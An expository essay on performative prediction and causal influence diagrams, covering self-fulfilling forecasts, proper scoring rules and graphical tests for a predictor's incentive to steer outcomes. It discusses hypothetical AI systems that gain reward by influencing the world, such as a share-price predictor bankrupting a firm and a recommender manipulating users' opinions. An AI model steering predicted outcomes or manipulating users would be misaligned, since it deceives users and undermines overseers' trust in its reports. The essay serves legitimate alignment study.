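# Predictions as decisions: causal influence diagrams for supervised predictors and performative prediction

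## Background: predictions that change their outcomes, and the diagrams used to study them

A performative prediction is a prediction that causally affects the thing it predicts. Suppose a rating agency that lenders trust publishes a forecast that a firm will probably go bankrupt. In response, banks decline to renew the firm's loans, suppliers ask for cash in advance, and the firm, which might otherwise have survived the year, runs out of money. The forecast turns out to be accurate, partly because the agency published it.

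Cases like this complicate rewarding forecasters for accuracy, whether the forecaster is a person or a machine-learning system. A forecast can score well because it describes the outcome or because it moved the outcome towards what it described. The causal influence diagram (CID) is one tool for working out when rewarding accuracy also rewards moving the outcome. It is a graph of what a decision-maker chooses, knows and gains from. The ideas behind it come from several fields, including sociology, economics and weather forecasting.

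The best-known example of a forecast that brings itself about is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and make it so by withdrawing their money. He coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false when people first hold it and comes true because they act on it. He noted that the prophet will cite events as proof of having been right, although the bank would have lasted for years without the rumour. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a forecaster foresaw the failures or helped to cause them. Merton thought the effect was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In a footnote, he used the term "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite case, a prediction that fails because it changes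 people's behaviour.

Statistical models now make predictions that help cause or prevent the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a likely default. The higher payments then help cause the default. In hospitals, a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. A high predicted risk of readmission can instead lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. This is the result the hospital wants, but it makes the forecast less accurate.

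### Whether a public forecast can be correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar worry about the social sciences generally. He called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the myth in which a prophecy leads to the events that fulfil it.

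Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow from his premise, though the premise is hard to dispute, because a forecaster who knows how readers will react can allow for the reaction before publishing. Two 1954 papers made this precise, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections. In an election, a published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction could still come true.

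For a yes-or-no event, the argument needs only one function, the reaction curve f. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, called the report, then f(p) is the probability of the event once people have read it. For example, if the forecaster announces a 20% chance of default and creditors react in a way that makes the chance 35%, then f(0.2) = 0.35 and the report was wrong. A report is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, when f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after everyone has read it.

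Such a report exists if f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the report produce only small changes in the reaction. Let g(p) = f(p) − p be the gap between the resulting probability and the announced one. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) cannot be negative and g(1) cannot be positive. Since g is continuous whenever f is, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1. The 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of many quantities at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the one-dimensional case by noting that a line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal.

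Without continuity, there may be no accurate prediction to publish. Suppose a firm will certainly fail without state aid, and the government rescues it whenever the published probability of default is 0.5 or more. Any report below 0.5 then leads to certain default, and any other report leads to certain survival. The curve jumps across the diagonal without meeting it, so no published probability would be correct.

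Publishing a prediction seems to add more difficulty than Grunberg and Modigliani allowed when they concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction curve, including how far readers will believe the forecast, because a half-believed forecast produces a different curve with a different fixed point. The forecaster may therefore never find a correct public forecast, even if one exists. Palacio-Vera also cites Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model to farm prices, in which the market price never reached equilibrium if the public forecast was less than perfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction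 may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The 1954 proofs showed that the forecast exists but gave no procedure for finding it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides efficient procedures that learn from observed reactions and work even when the curve jumps. However, the forecaster may have to randomise, and the reports match outcomes on average rather than one at a time. In the rescue example, a forecaster could toss a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.50. The firm would default half of the time, and the average report would be 0.495. The paper belongs to the modern study of performative prediction in machine learning. Perdomo also warns that such forecasts can match outcomes and still be very uninformative.

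A continuous curve may also have more than one fixed point, and the number depends partly on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, because a forecast of light traffic on a road draws more of them to it. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a higher forecast always lowers the probability of the event, the curve slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. If a higher forecast raises the probability, the curve slopes upwards and may cross several times, so that several incompatible forecasts would each come true if published. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards the freedom to choose among such answers as the real hazard in oracles, which are AI systems that only answer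 questions.

### Proper scoring rules

Whether a forecaster has any reason to publish a self-consistent report, when one exists, depends on the reward, which is usually a score that compares the report with what happened. The theory of such scores began when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters may find it easier to study how different forecasts affect the verification score than to study the weather. The result was "hedging" or "playing the system", in which a forecaster states something other than what he thinks will occur. Brier wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and thought he could devise one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

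For a yes-or-no outcome, write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier score in its common modern form is (p − y)², the squared distance between report and outcome. Lower is better on that convention, so it is really a loss. With a minus sign in front it becomes a score to maximise:

score = −(p − y)²

The best possible value is 0 and the worst is −1. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for both categories, rain and no rain, which doubles every value but doesn't change any ranking.

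A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than report its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the condition to McCarthy in 1956. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to check it. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability q. With probability q the score will be −(1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be −p². The expected score is therefore

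−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The report p appears only in the first term on the right, which reaches its maximum of zero when p = q. Honest reporting is therefore the forecaster's only optimal strategy. The second term is the loss that remains under honest reporting, and it comes from the uncertainty of the event. This loss is largest, at 0.25, when q = 0.5, and it is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

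Brier's example used ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. On the modern scale, a forecaster who couldn't tell wet days from dry ones would have averaged −0.21 by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, and −0.22 by forecasting 20% every time. The actual forecasts averaged about −0.095 because they distinguished wet days from dry ones.

Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Metaculus uses this rule, while Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score. The choice between the two affects how imperfect forecasters rank, but the honest report is best under either rule.

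Propriety guarantees honesty only when the report does not affect the outcome, because the algebra holds q fixed while p varies. This assumption was harmless for Brier's purpose, since rain does not depend on the forecast. But when people react to the report, q is f(p), and changing the report changes both terms of the expression.

The standard way of treating scores as equivalent relies on the same assumption. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scores as equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor and an added amount that depends only on the outcome. That amount can affect the choice of report if the report can affect the outcome, but not otherwise.

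### Causal influence diagrams

A score measures how well a report did. To work out which report would score best, we also need to specify what the forecaster knows when it reports and what the report can change. Influence diagrams do this for any kind of decision. Decision analysts developed them to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of a system that training has optimised for some objective. In a causal influence diagram, every arrow stands for a cause.

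A fitness app makes a convenient first diagram. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, consider an app that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the app cannot measure, so it relies on a step count from a tracker. The drawing has four nodes:

| Node | Kind | Shape | Arrows into it |
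|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | chance | circle | none |
| Step count | chance | circle | from physical activity |
| Calorie advice | decision | rectangle | from step count (dotted) |
| Fitness | utility | octagon | from physical activity and calorie advice |

Chance nodes, called structure nodes in the 2021 paper, represent quantities determined by the environment. A decision node represents what the system chooses, and a utility node represents what its choices are meant to maximise. The arrows between nodes can never form a loop. The dotted arrow into the decision is an information link, which means the app has the step count when it gives its advice. No such link runs from physical activity, so the app has to choose its advice without that information. Missing arrows also represent assumptions. Because there is no arrow from calorie advice to physical activity, the advice is assumed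 not to change how much the user exercises.

The graph shows only which quantities bear directly on which others. A model also specifies the values each node can take and, for every node except the decision, the probability of each value given the nodes that point to it. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for making the decision based on what the system observes. Together, the model and policy determine the probabilities of all values in the diagram, so one can compute the expected utility. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

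In a made-up example, half of all users are active and half are inactive. The tracker shows a high count for 80% of active users and 20% of inactive ones. The app can recommend a large intake, which suits active users, or a small one, which suits inactive users. Utility is 1 if the advice suits the user and 0 otherwise. An app that ignores the tracker and gives everyone the same advice has an expected utility of 0.5. Recommending a large intake for a high count and a small one for a low count raises this to 0.8. That policy is optimal, so the information link is worth 0.3.

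An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a quantity X to a value x from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so the intervention can affect only quantities reached by following the arrows forwards from X. Intervening is different from observing. Among users whose tracker shows a high step count, 80% are active, since activity usually raises the count. If someone shakes every tracker until it shows a high count, that is do(step count = high), and the share of active users stays at 50%. The app then recommends a large intake to everybody, and its expected utility drops back to 0.5.

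The reaction curve is an interventional quantity in this sense. It gives the probability of the event when the forecaster sets the report to p, written do(report = p). Estimating it from past data might be misleading, because agencies tend to publish gloomy forecasts about firms that are already weak. Default would therefore be more common after gloomy forecasts even if nobody read them.

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which each chance node is a fixed function of its parents and a separate random input. An intervention replaces one function with a constant and keeps the random inputs the same. This makes it possible to ask what would have happened to the same user under different advice, which cannot be determined from averages over many users. They analyze diagrams with a single decision, which they consider enough for supervised learning, where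 a predictor is trained on examples with known answers.

A CID predicts the behaviour of an optimal policy. A trained system may perform worse than that policy, or may have learned something else that happened to do well in training. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to associate the plain causal graph with a "physical stance" and the influence diagram with an "intentional stance", which treats a system as having an aim.

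### A firm that may default

A numerical case will make the different ways of rewarding a forecaster comparable. A firm may default on its debts within the year, with y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it does not. A forecaster states a probability of default p. If creditors read the forecast, default has probability

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p

The figures are illustrative. The 0.1 is the risk that remains when the published probability is zero, because the firm might lose its main customer however calm its creditors are. The 0.4 measures how strongly the forecast influences the creditors. Each ten percentage points added to the published probability add four to the real one, because more creditors call in their loans. The forecast is therefore partly self-fulfilling, but the effect is too weak to make every possible forecast accurate.

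| Published report p | Resulting probability of default f(p) | Gap f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 1/6 (about 0.167) | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The self-consistent report solves p = 0.1 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.1 and p = 1/6. This is the only solution, because the curve is a straight line with a slope below 1 and crosses the diagonal once. A report below 1/6 is too optimistic, and one above it is too pessimistic.

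A forecaster must know the slope to find 1/6, which is the practical difficulty Palacio-Vera raised. A forecaster who thought creditors were only half as responsive as they are, with a slope of 0.2, would solve p = 0.1 + 0.2p and publish 0.125. The actual probability of default would then be 0.15.

If nobody reads a forecast, because the forecaster either made none or did not publish one, the probability of default is 0.3. Heitzig calls the corresponding quantity in his own model the no-information baseline. This probability is a separate fact about the creditors and cannot be derived from the formula for f. Without a forecast, the creditors are nervous and behave just as they would after reading a forecast of 0.5. The firm is therefore less likely to default with any published forecast below 0.5 than with no forecast.

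## How a supervised predictor is drawn as a decision

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats a supervised predictor as a system that answers questions. Its diagram has a question, an answer, a state of the world and a reward. In the terms used so far, the question is the set of features the predictor sees, the answer is its report, the state is the label, and the reward is the score.

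A lender might train a model this way on the records of past firms. The middle columns below show the resulting diagram, and the last column shows what changes if the report can affect the outcome.

| Node | Kind | Default example | Arrows in ordinary supervised learning | Arrows if the report affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | chance | the firm's accounts | none from the report | the same |
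| Report | decision | probability of default | from the features (information link) | the same |
| Label | chance | whether the firm defaulted | from the features, or from causes they share | the same, plus one from the report |
| Score | utility | negative squared error | from the report and the label | the same |

Under Everitt and colleagues' rule for drawing arrows, a directed path should run from one node to another if and only if an outside change to the first could change the second. Suppose the training records include a firm that failed in 2015, and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of default. If someone changes that output to 0.2, the score for the firm falls from −0.01 to −0.64, so an arrow runs from report to score. The change does not affect whether the firm failed, so no arrow runs from report to label. That arrow is also absent whenever the labels come from a process that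 the model's output cannot affect, such as a person captioning photographs.

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues has a second diagram of this kind. A university wants to predict new students' grades from their gender and the high school they attended. In the hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects the grade. Accuracy depends on the predicted grade and the actual grade, and no arrow runs from the predicted grade to the actual one. Knowing the school improves accuracy because the school carries information about the grade, while knowing gender doesn't help because gender has no bearing on grades in this cohort.

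Leaving out that arrow assumes that the predictions don't affect the actual grades, which could easily be false. If the university gave extra teaching to students with low predicted grades, their actual grades would depend on the predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how some American school districts already predict which students are unlikely to graduate and spend more on helping them.

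### Adding an arrow from the report to the outcome

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, draw the performative case as a causal graph that differs from ordinary supervised learning only by an arrow from the prediction to the outcome. The outcome then depends on the features directly and also through the prediction. They write its average value for someone with features x who receives the prediction ŷ as

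E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

For a yes-or-no outcome and a single firm with fixed accounts, this is the reaction curve f. Their examples include the property site Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

In the corresponding influence diagram, the report can raise the score by matching the outcome or by moving the outcome to where it is easier to match. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that predicts share prices and earns its reward after people have traded on the prediction. If investors trusted the system enough, its forecast that a share will soon be worthless could cause the company to fail and earn the system the full reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the system has an incentive to influence the world, because there is a path from report to outcome to score.

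The same network, with the same weights and inputs, can belong in either diagram, depending on how the labels used to score it in training were produced. The firm in the running example defaults with probability 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast. A predictor trained on many such firms, with its forecasts left unpublished, learns to report 0.3. Once the lender publishes that figure, only 22% of the firms default. The predictor still reports 0.3, because nothing in its training depended on how creditors react. Everitt and colleagues say that a deployed supervised system keeps acting as if its answer had no effect on the label, whether or not it has one. To predict what such a system will report, we therefore need the diagram of its training, even if the diagram of its deployment has an extra arrow.

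Because gloomy forecasts tend to go to firms that are already weak, it may not be possible to tell from past records whether the extra arrow belongs in the diagram. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when the predictions are a fixed function of the features, since firms with the same accounts then always receive the same forecast. Adding randomness to the predictions solves the problem. Coarse predictions, such as letter ratings, can also solve it, because two firms with almost identical accounts may fall on opposite sides of a boundary and receive different ratings. A third solution is possible when the deployed model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. All three require the agency to have recorded its predictions along with the outcomes, which is not standard practice.

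Whether a forecast can be right also depends on the choice of outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example in which policy-makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. No forecast of the number of cases can then be right, just as no published default probability was right for the firm that the government would rescue. The forecaster can instead predict cases *given* distancing and cases *given* no distancing. The forecast affects cases only through the decision to distance, so it has no effect on them once that decision is fixed. The paper calls such a target forecast-invariant.

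### Choosing a report and choosing a model

So far each decision has been a single report about a single firm. In most of the machine-learning literature on performative prediction, the decision is instead which model to deploy. A model is a rule for turning features into reports, and its parameters θ are a list of numbers that determine the rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the world's response with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes after the model with parameters θ goes into use.

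They then define the risk of a model as its average loss on some distribution. Ordinary supervised learning searches for the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D), where D stays the same throughout the search. In the performative case, the loss that the deployed model will actually suffer is

Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters θ now appear twice, first because they determine the predictions and again because they determine the data. A search that varies only the first θ ignores the model's influence on the world, while one that varies both accounts for it.

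Kehrenberg and colleagues compare deploying models to a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible model is a machine, and its risk determines the payout. Whoever deploys the model learns more than the gambler, because they see all the resulting data as well as the payout. In the basic version, the world's response depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones.

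The model level covers some effects that an arrow from report to outcome leaves out. If loan applicants find out that a bank's model favours regular payments, they may change their payment habits before the bank makes any prediction about them. The deployed model has then changed the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss the narrower case in which the features don't change and the model affects the outcome only through individual predictions. In that case, anyone who knows how the outcome depends on the features and the prediction can work out what data any candidate model would produce without deploying it.

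Even in the narrower case, choosing a model can differ from choosing each report separately, because one model has to serve many firms. Suppose a model must report the same default probability p for every firm in a rating class. Half the firms have creditors who react to the report, so these firms default with probability 0.1 + 0.4p. The other firms' creditors never read forecasts, and their default probability is always 0.3. Separate self-consistent reports would be 1/6 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. With one shared report, the average default probability is 0.2 + 0.2p, which equals p at 0.25. This report is correct for the class as a whole, but the first group defaults 20% of the time and the second 30%.

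Replacing one model with another also changes the labels. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the extra error when a model learns from data collected under one deployed model and is then applied to data produced under another. When predictions have a linear effect of strength α, the extra squared error is α² times the average squared difference between the two deployed models' predictions. In the loan-default example, α is 0.4. If the lender publishes 0.5 while collecting data, 30% of firms default and the model learns to predict 0.3. If the lender then publishes 0.3, the published figure changes by 0.2 and the default rate by 0.08. The new forecast is therefore 0.08 away from the true probability, which adds 0.0064 to the squared error.

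### Whether a trained network decides anything

Most predictors learn by gradient descent. Each step computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of examples, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough steps, the network's reports score well. Calling such a report a decision may seem strange, because nobody has listed the possible reports and picked one.

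A decision node in an influence diagram is a variable whose rule the diagram leaves unspecified, on the assumption that some process will supply a rule that achieves high utility. That process can be, for example, deliberation or gradient descent, so "decision" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech.

A second difficulty is that the utility seems to disappear after training. A deployed predictor usually has frozen parameters and receives no reward for being right. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and call the utility in such cases "a kind of fiction". But the frozen system still behaves as if it were maximising the score used in training, because training selected its parameters for that score. On Dennett's intentional stance, treating the system as though it had an aim is justified if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside the machine corresponds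 to the utility node.

Everitt and colleagues note that the stance gives little help with inputs crafted to fool an imperfect system, or with mistakes caused by limited computing power. It also assumes that the system "knows" the situation in the diagram, either because its designers built it for that situation or because it trained there. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as a limit that more intelligent systems approach.

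### A causal test for agents

Predictive success is a loose standard for deciding what gets a decision node. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental standard, by which an agent is a system whose policy would change if its actions had different consequences. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

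In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. It therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start choosing left.

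To record such results, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for every variable, called a mechanism node, which represents the rule that sets the variable's value. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism node to the mouse's shows that the mouse's rule adapts to the cheese's rule. Further experiments distinguish ends from means. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so position is only a means. The mouse's rule would stop responding to the cheese's location if the mouse's choice had no effects at all, which marks the choice as a decision.

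The result depends on whether we include the process that made the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and fails the test. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A frozen predictor fails for the same reason, so any decision in the diagram belongs to the predictor and its training together.

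The training process that learned 0.3 from unread forecasts does not adapt to the effect of reports on defaults. If creditors became half as responsive to published forecasts, its training records would be the same, and so would its report. It does adapt to other changes. If a recession raised the default rate without forecasts to 40%, retraining would produce a report of 0.4, and a score that rewarded inaccuracy would also change the report. The process therefore counts as an agent in a weak sense, with the report as its decision and the score as its utility, but it has no tendency to steer defaults.

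Suppose the lender publishes its forecasts and refits the model every year to the defaults that followed. It starts at 0.3, sees 22% of firms default, publishes 0.22, sees 18.8% default, and gradually approaches the self-consistent report of 1/6. If creditors were half as responsive, the same procedure would settle at 0.125. The process adapts when the effect of its reports changes, so it passes the informal test. But the lender never preferred one report to another because of its effect on defaults. At each refit, it took the previous year's defaults as given and fitted the model to them.

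A lender could instead try different reports on similar firms and keep whichever earned the best score. This lender would also adapt to some changes in the curve, but it would do so because the report's effect on defaults changes its score. The informal test does not distinguish a lender that tracks the outcome from one that steers it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure recovers the right diagram, but only for agents that maximise expected utility after every change, and a lender that refits yearly does not necessarily do that.

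A related test does separate the two lenders. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, count an outcome as intended if the agent would behave differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow without her. For each lender, we hold the default rate at the level its published report produced, then retrain it. The refitting lender had settled on a report of 1/6 with a default rate of 1/6, so its report stays the same. The experimenting lender may have settled on a report that differed from the resulting default rate, because the change in the outcome improved its score by more than the mismatch reduced it. In that case, reporting the fixed rate scores best, so the lender's report changes.

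### How much the drawing decides

These tests also show that one diagram can have two meanings. Everitt and colleagues (2021) consider a system that recommends posts and might manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that changing the real user's opinions no longer increases its reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the user model came from. If it learned from the clicks of past users who had already seen recommendations, then a change in how people react to posts would change the model, and with it the recommender's policy. The original proposal did require a click model free of such effects, but the diagram looks the same with or without them.

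The same problem can go unnoticed in default records. In the running example, the default rate is 30% both without a forecast and after a published forecast of 0.5, so a file showing that rate could come from either case. If creditors had been half as responsive, the file would be unchanged in the first case, but in the second it would show a default rate of 20%, and a predictor trained on it would report 0.2. A diagram with no arrow between report and label doesn't distinguish the two cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust an analysis of incentives based on the diagram alone only if the rules behind its chance and utility nodes do not respond to other rules.

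Which node is the decision can depend on what the modeller includes. In one example, a diagram contains a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. The blueprint is the decision, but if the modeller leaves it out, the thermometer becomes the decision. Similarly, a diagram that omits a predictor's parameters will show the report as the decision that training optimised.

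This freedom lends some support to the objection that the approach is circular. The modeller draws the report as a decision and the score as a utility, observes that a rational decision-maker would want to influence the outcome, and then attributes that aim to a network that nobody has shown to have aims. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the unease behind this objection, noting that researchers often write that a system acts "as if" it pursued an incentive without making clear what the phrase means.

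The reply is that experiments can give the phrase a meaning. We can change the consequences of the reports, train the predictor again, and see whether its reports change. They might not, as with the predictor trained on unread forecasts, so the diagram does not guarantee its own conclusion. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but experiments on behaviour can also lead us to attribute intentions too readily. Ward and colleagues warn that their behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. In one of their trials, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. The definition is guaranteed to agree with one based on the system's own beliefs and goals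 only if the system is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain, and these conditions bring back part of what the objection questioned.

Everitt has defended a more modest aim for *Discovering Agents*. Commenting on the Alignment Forum post in which its first author, zac_kenton, presented the work, he wrote that its primary value is conceptual clarification and that whether practical algorithms exist for inferring causes is almost irrelevant. On this reading, a modeller who draws the report as a decision claims only that, if training finds the reports that score best, the diagram shows which variables those reports could influence to improve the score. Whether a particular training procedure finds them is a separate question, which a lender can begin to answer by checking whether creditors saw the forecasts before the defaults that went into its training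 data.

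## The graphical test for an incentive to steer the outcome

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) provides a way to find the variables that a report could usefully influence. It defines an instrumental control incentive, which exists when a decision-maker gains or loses utility through its decision's effect on a particular variable. To check for this incentive on a diagram, we look for a directed path, meaning one that follows the arrows forwards, from the decision through that variable to a utility node.

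### Isolating one effect of a report

A published forecast affects its own score by two routes. The scorer compares it with what happened, and creditors read it and react, which changes what happens. To see whether the second route matters, suppose the forecaster could send one number to the scorer and a different number to the creditors. If the creditors' number affects the expected score, the forecaster has an incentive to control the outcome. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the general definition similarly in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by imagining an agent with two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable in question and one that affects it in every other way.

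The formal version uses a nested counterfactual, which is one "what if" inside another. Let X_d be the value a variable X would take if the decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value but the decision itself did not change. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. This affects students' test results directly, and indirectly by changing attendance. To isolate the indirect effect, we ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were the same as if it had gone online.

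Definition 17 in the 2021 paper applies this to diagrams with a single decision. Let pa stand for what the decision-maker observes before deciding, such as a firm's accounts. In that situation there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa] for some alternative decision d

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected utility of following the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility when X alone takes the value it would have had under decision d. The phrase "for some alternative decision d" comes from Carey and colleagues' earlier version of the definition. The 2021 version leaves it implicit.

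In the firm-default example, X is whether the firm defaults and U is the score. The best report is 0, because it makes default least likely, and so easiest to predict. Default then has probability 0.1 and the expected score is −0.1.

To work out the other side, let the random input behind each firm's default be a number drawn from 1 to 100. A firm defaults if its number is at most 100 × f(p), so firms with numbers up to 10 default after a report of 0, and firms with numbers up to 50 default after a report of 1. If the scorer receives 0 but the creditors receive 1, the firms numbered 11 to 50 also default, though they would have survived if the creditors had also received 0. A report of 0 scores −1 for each default and 0 for each survival, so the expected score falls from −0.1 to −0.5. Because the two scores differ, the forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on default.

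Here the alternative number would have lowered the forecaster's score. The definition also covers gains, which are possible because a single report normally has to serve both the scorer and the creditors. Suppose a pessimistic forecast led the firm's owners to put in more money, so that f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. The best single report is then about 0.39, with an expected score of −0.23. If the forecaster could report 0.39 to the scorer and 1 to everyone else, its expected score would rise to −0.17.

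### The path criterion and its proof

This calculation requires the reaction curve, which a lender may not know, but the test in Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* uses only the diagram. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram "admits" an incentive if the incentive arises under at least one choice of values, functions and probabilities that fits the arrows.

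One half of the proof shows that an incentive requires a path from the decision through X to utility. If there is no such path, then either no path runs from the decision to X or no path runs from X to utility, because two such paths would together form one through X. If the decision cannot reach X, then X_d equals X for every decision d and every draw of the random inputs, so substituting X_d for X leaves utility unchanged. If X cannot reach utility, then utility stays the same whatever value we substitute for X. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, for any numbers and any policy.

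The other half starts from a diagram that has a path and constructs a model with an incentive. Every variable takes the value 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The utility at the end of the path therefore equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1. If X instead took the value it would have under a decision of 0, every later variable on the path would also be 0, and utility would fall from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on X.

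In the constructed model, the firm does whatever the forecast announces, and the "score" is 1 if the firm defaults and 0 if it survives, so it measures default, not accuracy. The theorem allows any utility function that fits the arrows, including many that nobody would use to grade a forecast. A path through the outcome therefore doesn't prove that the Brier score, or any other measure of accuracy, creates an incentive in a given case. Proving that requires numbers like those for the firm.

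The negative half of the theorem is more useful to a designer, because a missing path rules out the incentive under every score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) uses this half in reinforcement learning to show that an agent rewarded only for its current step has no incentive to control later steps.

### Four diagrams for the same forecaster

The same predictor can have an incentive to influence defaults in one arrangement and none in another. In all four diagrams below, an arrow runs directly from the predictor's report to the score, because the score depends on the prediction.

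| Arrangement | Other arrows that matter | Does the diagram admit an incentive on default? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed in advance | default → score | No |
| Report affects the scored outcome | report → default → score | Yes |
| Report affects an outcome that is not scored | report → default; separate label → score | No |
| Report affects a reader, who affects the outcome | report → creditors' confidence → default → score | Yes, and on confidence too |

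When the lender trains the predictor on old records or unread forecasts, default affects the score, but the report cannot affect default because creditors never receive it. The predictor trained on unread forecasts reports 0.3 and has an expected score of −0.21.

If creditors read the report before the scored default, the path is complete. This is the arrangement behind the comparison of −0.1 with −0.5.

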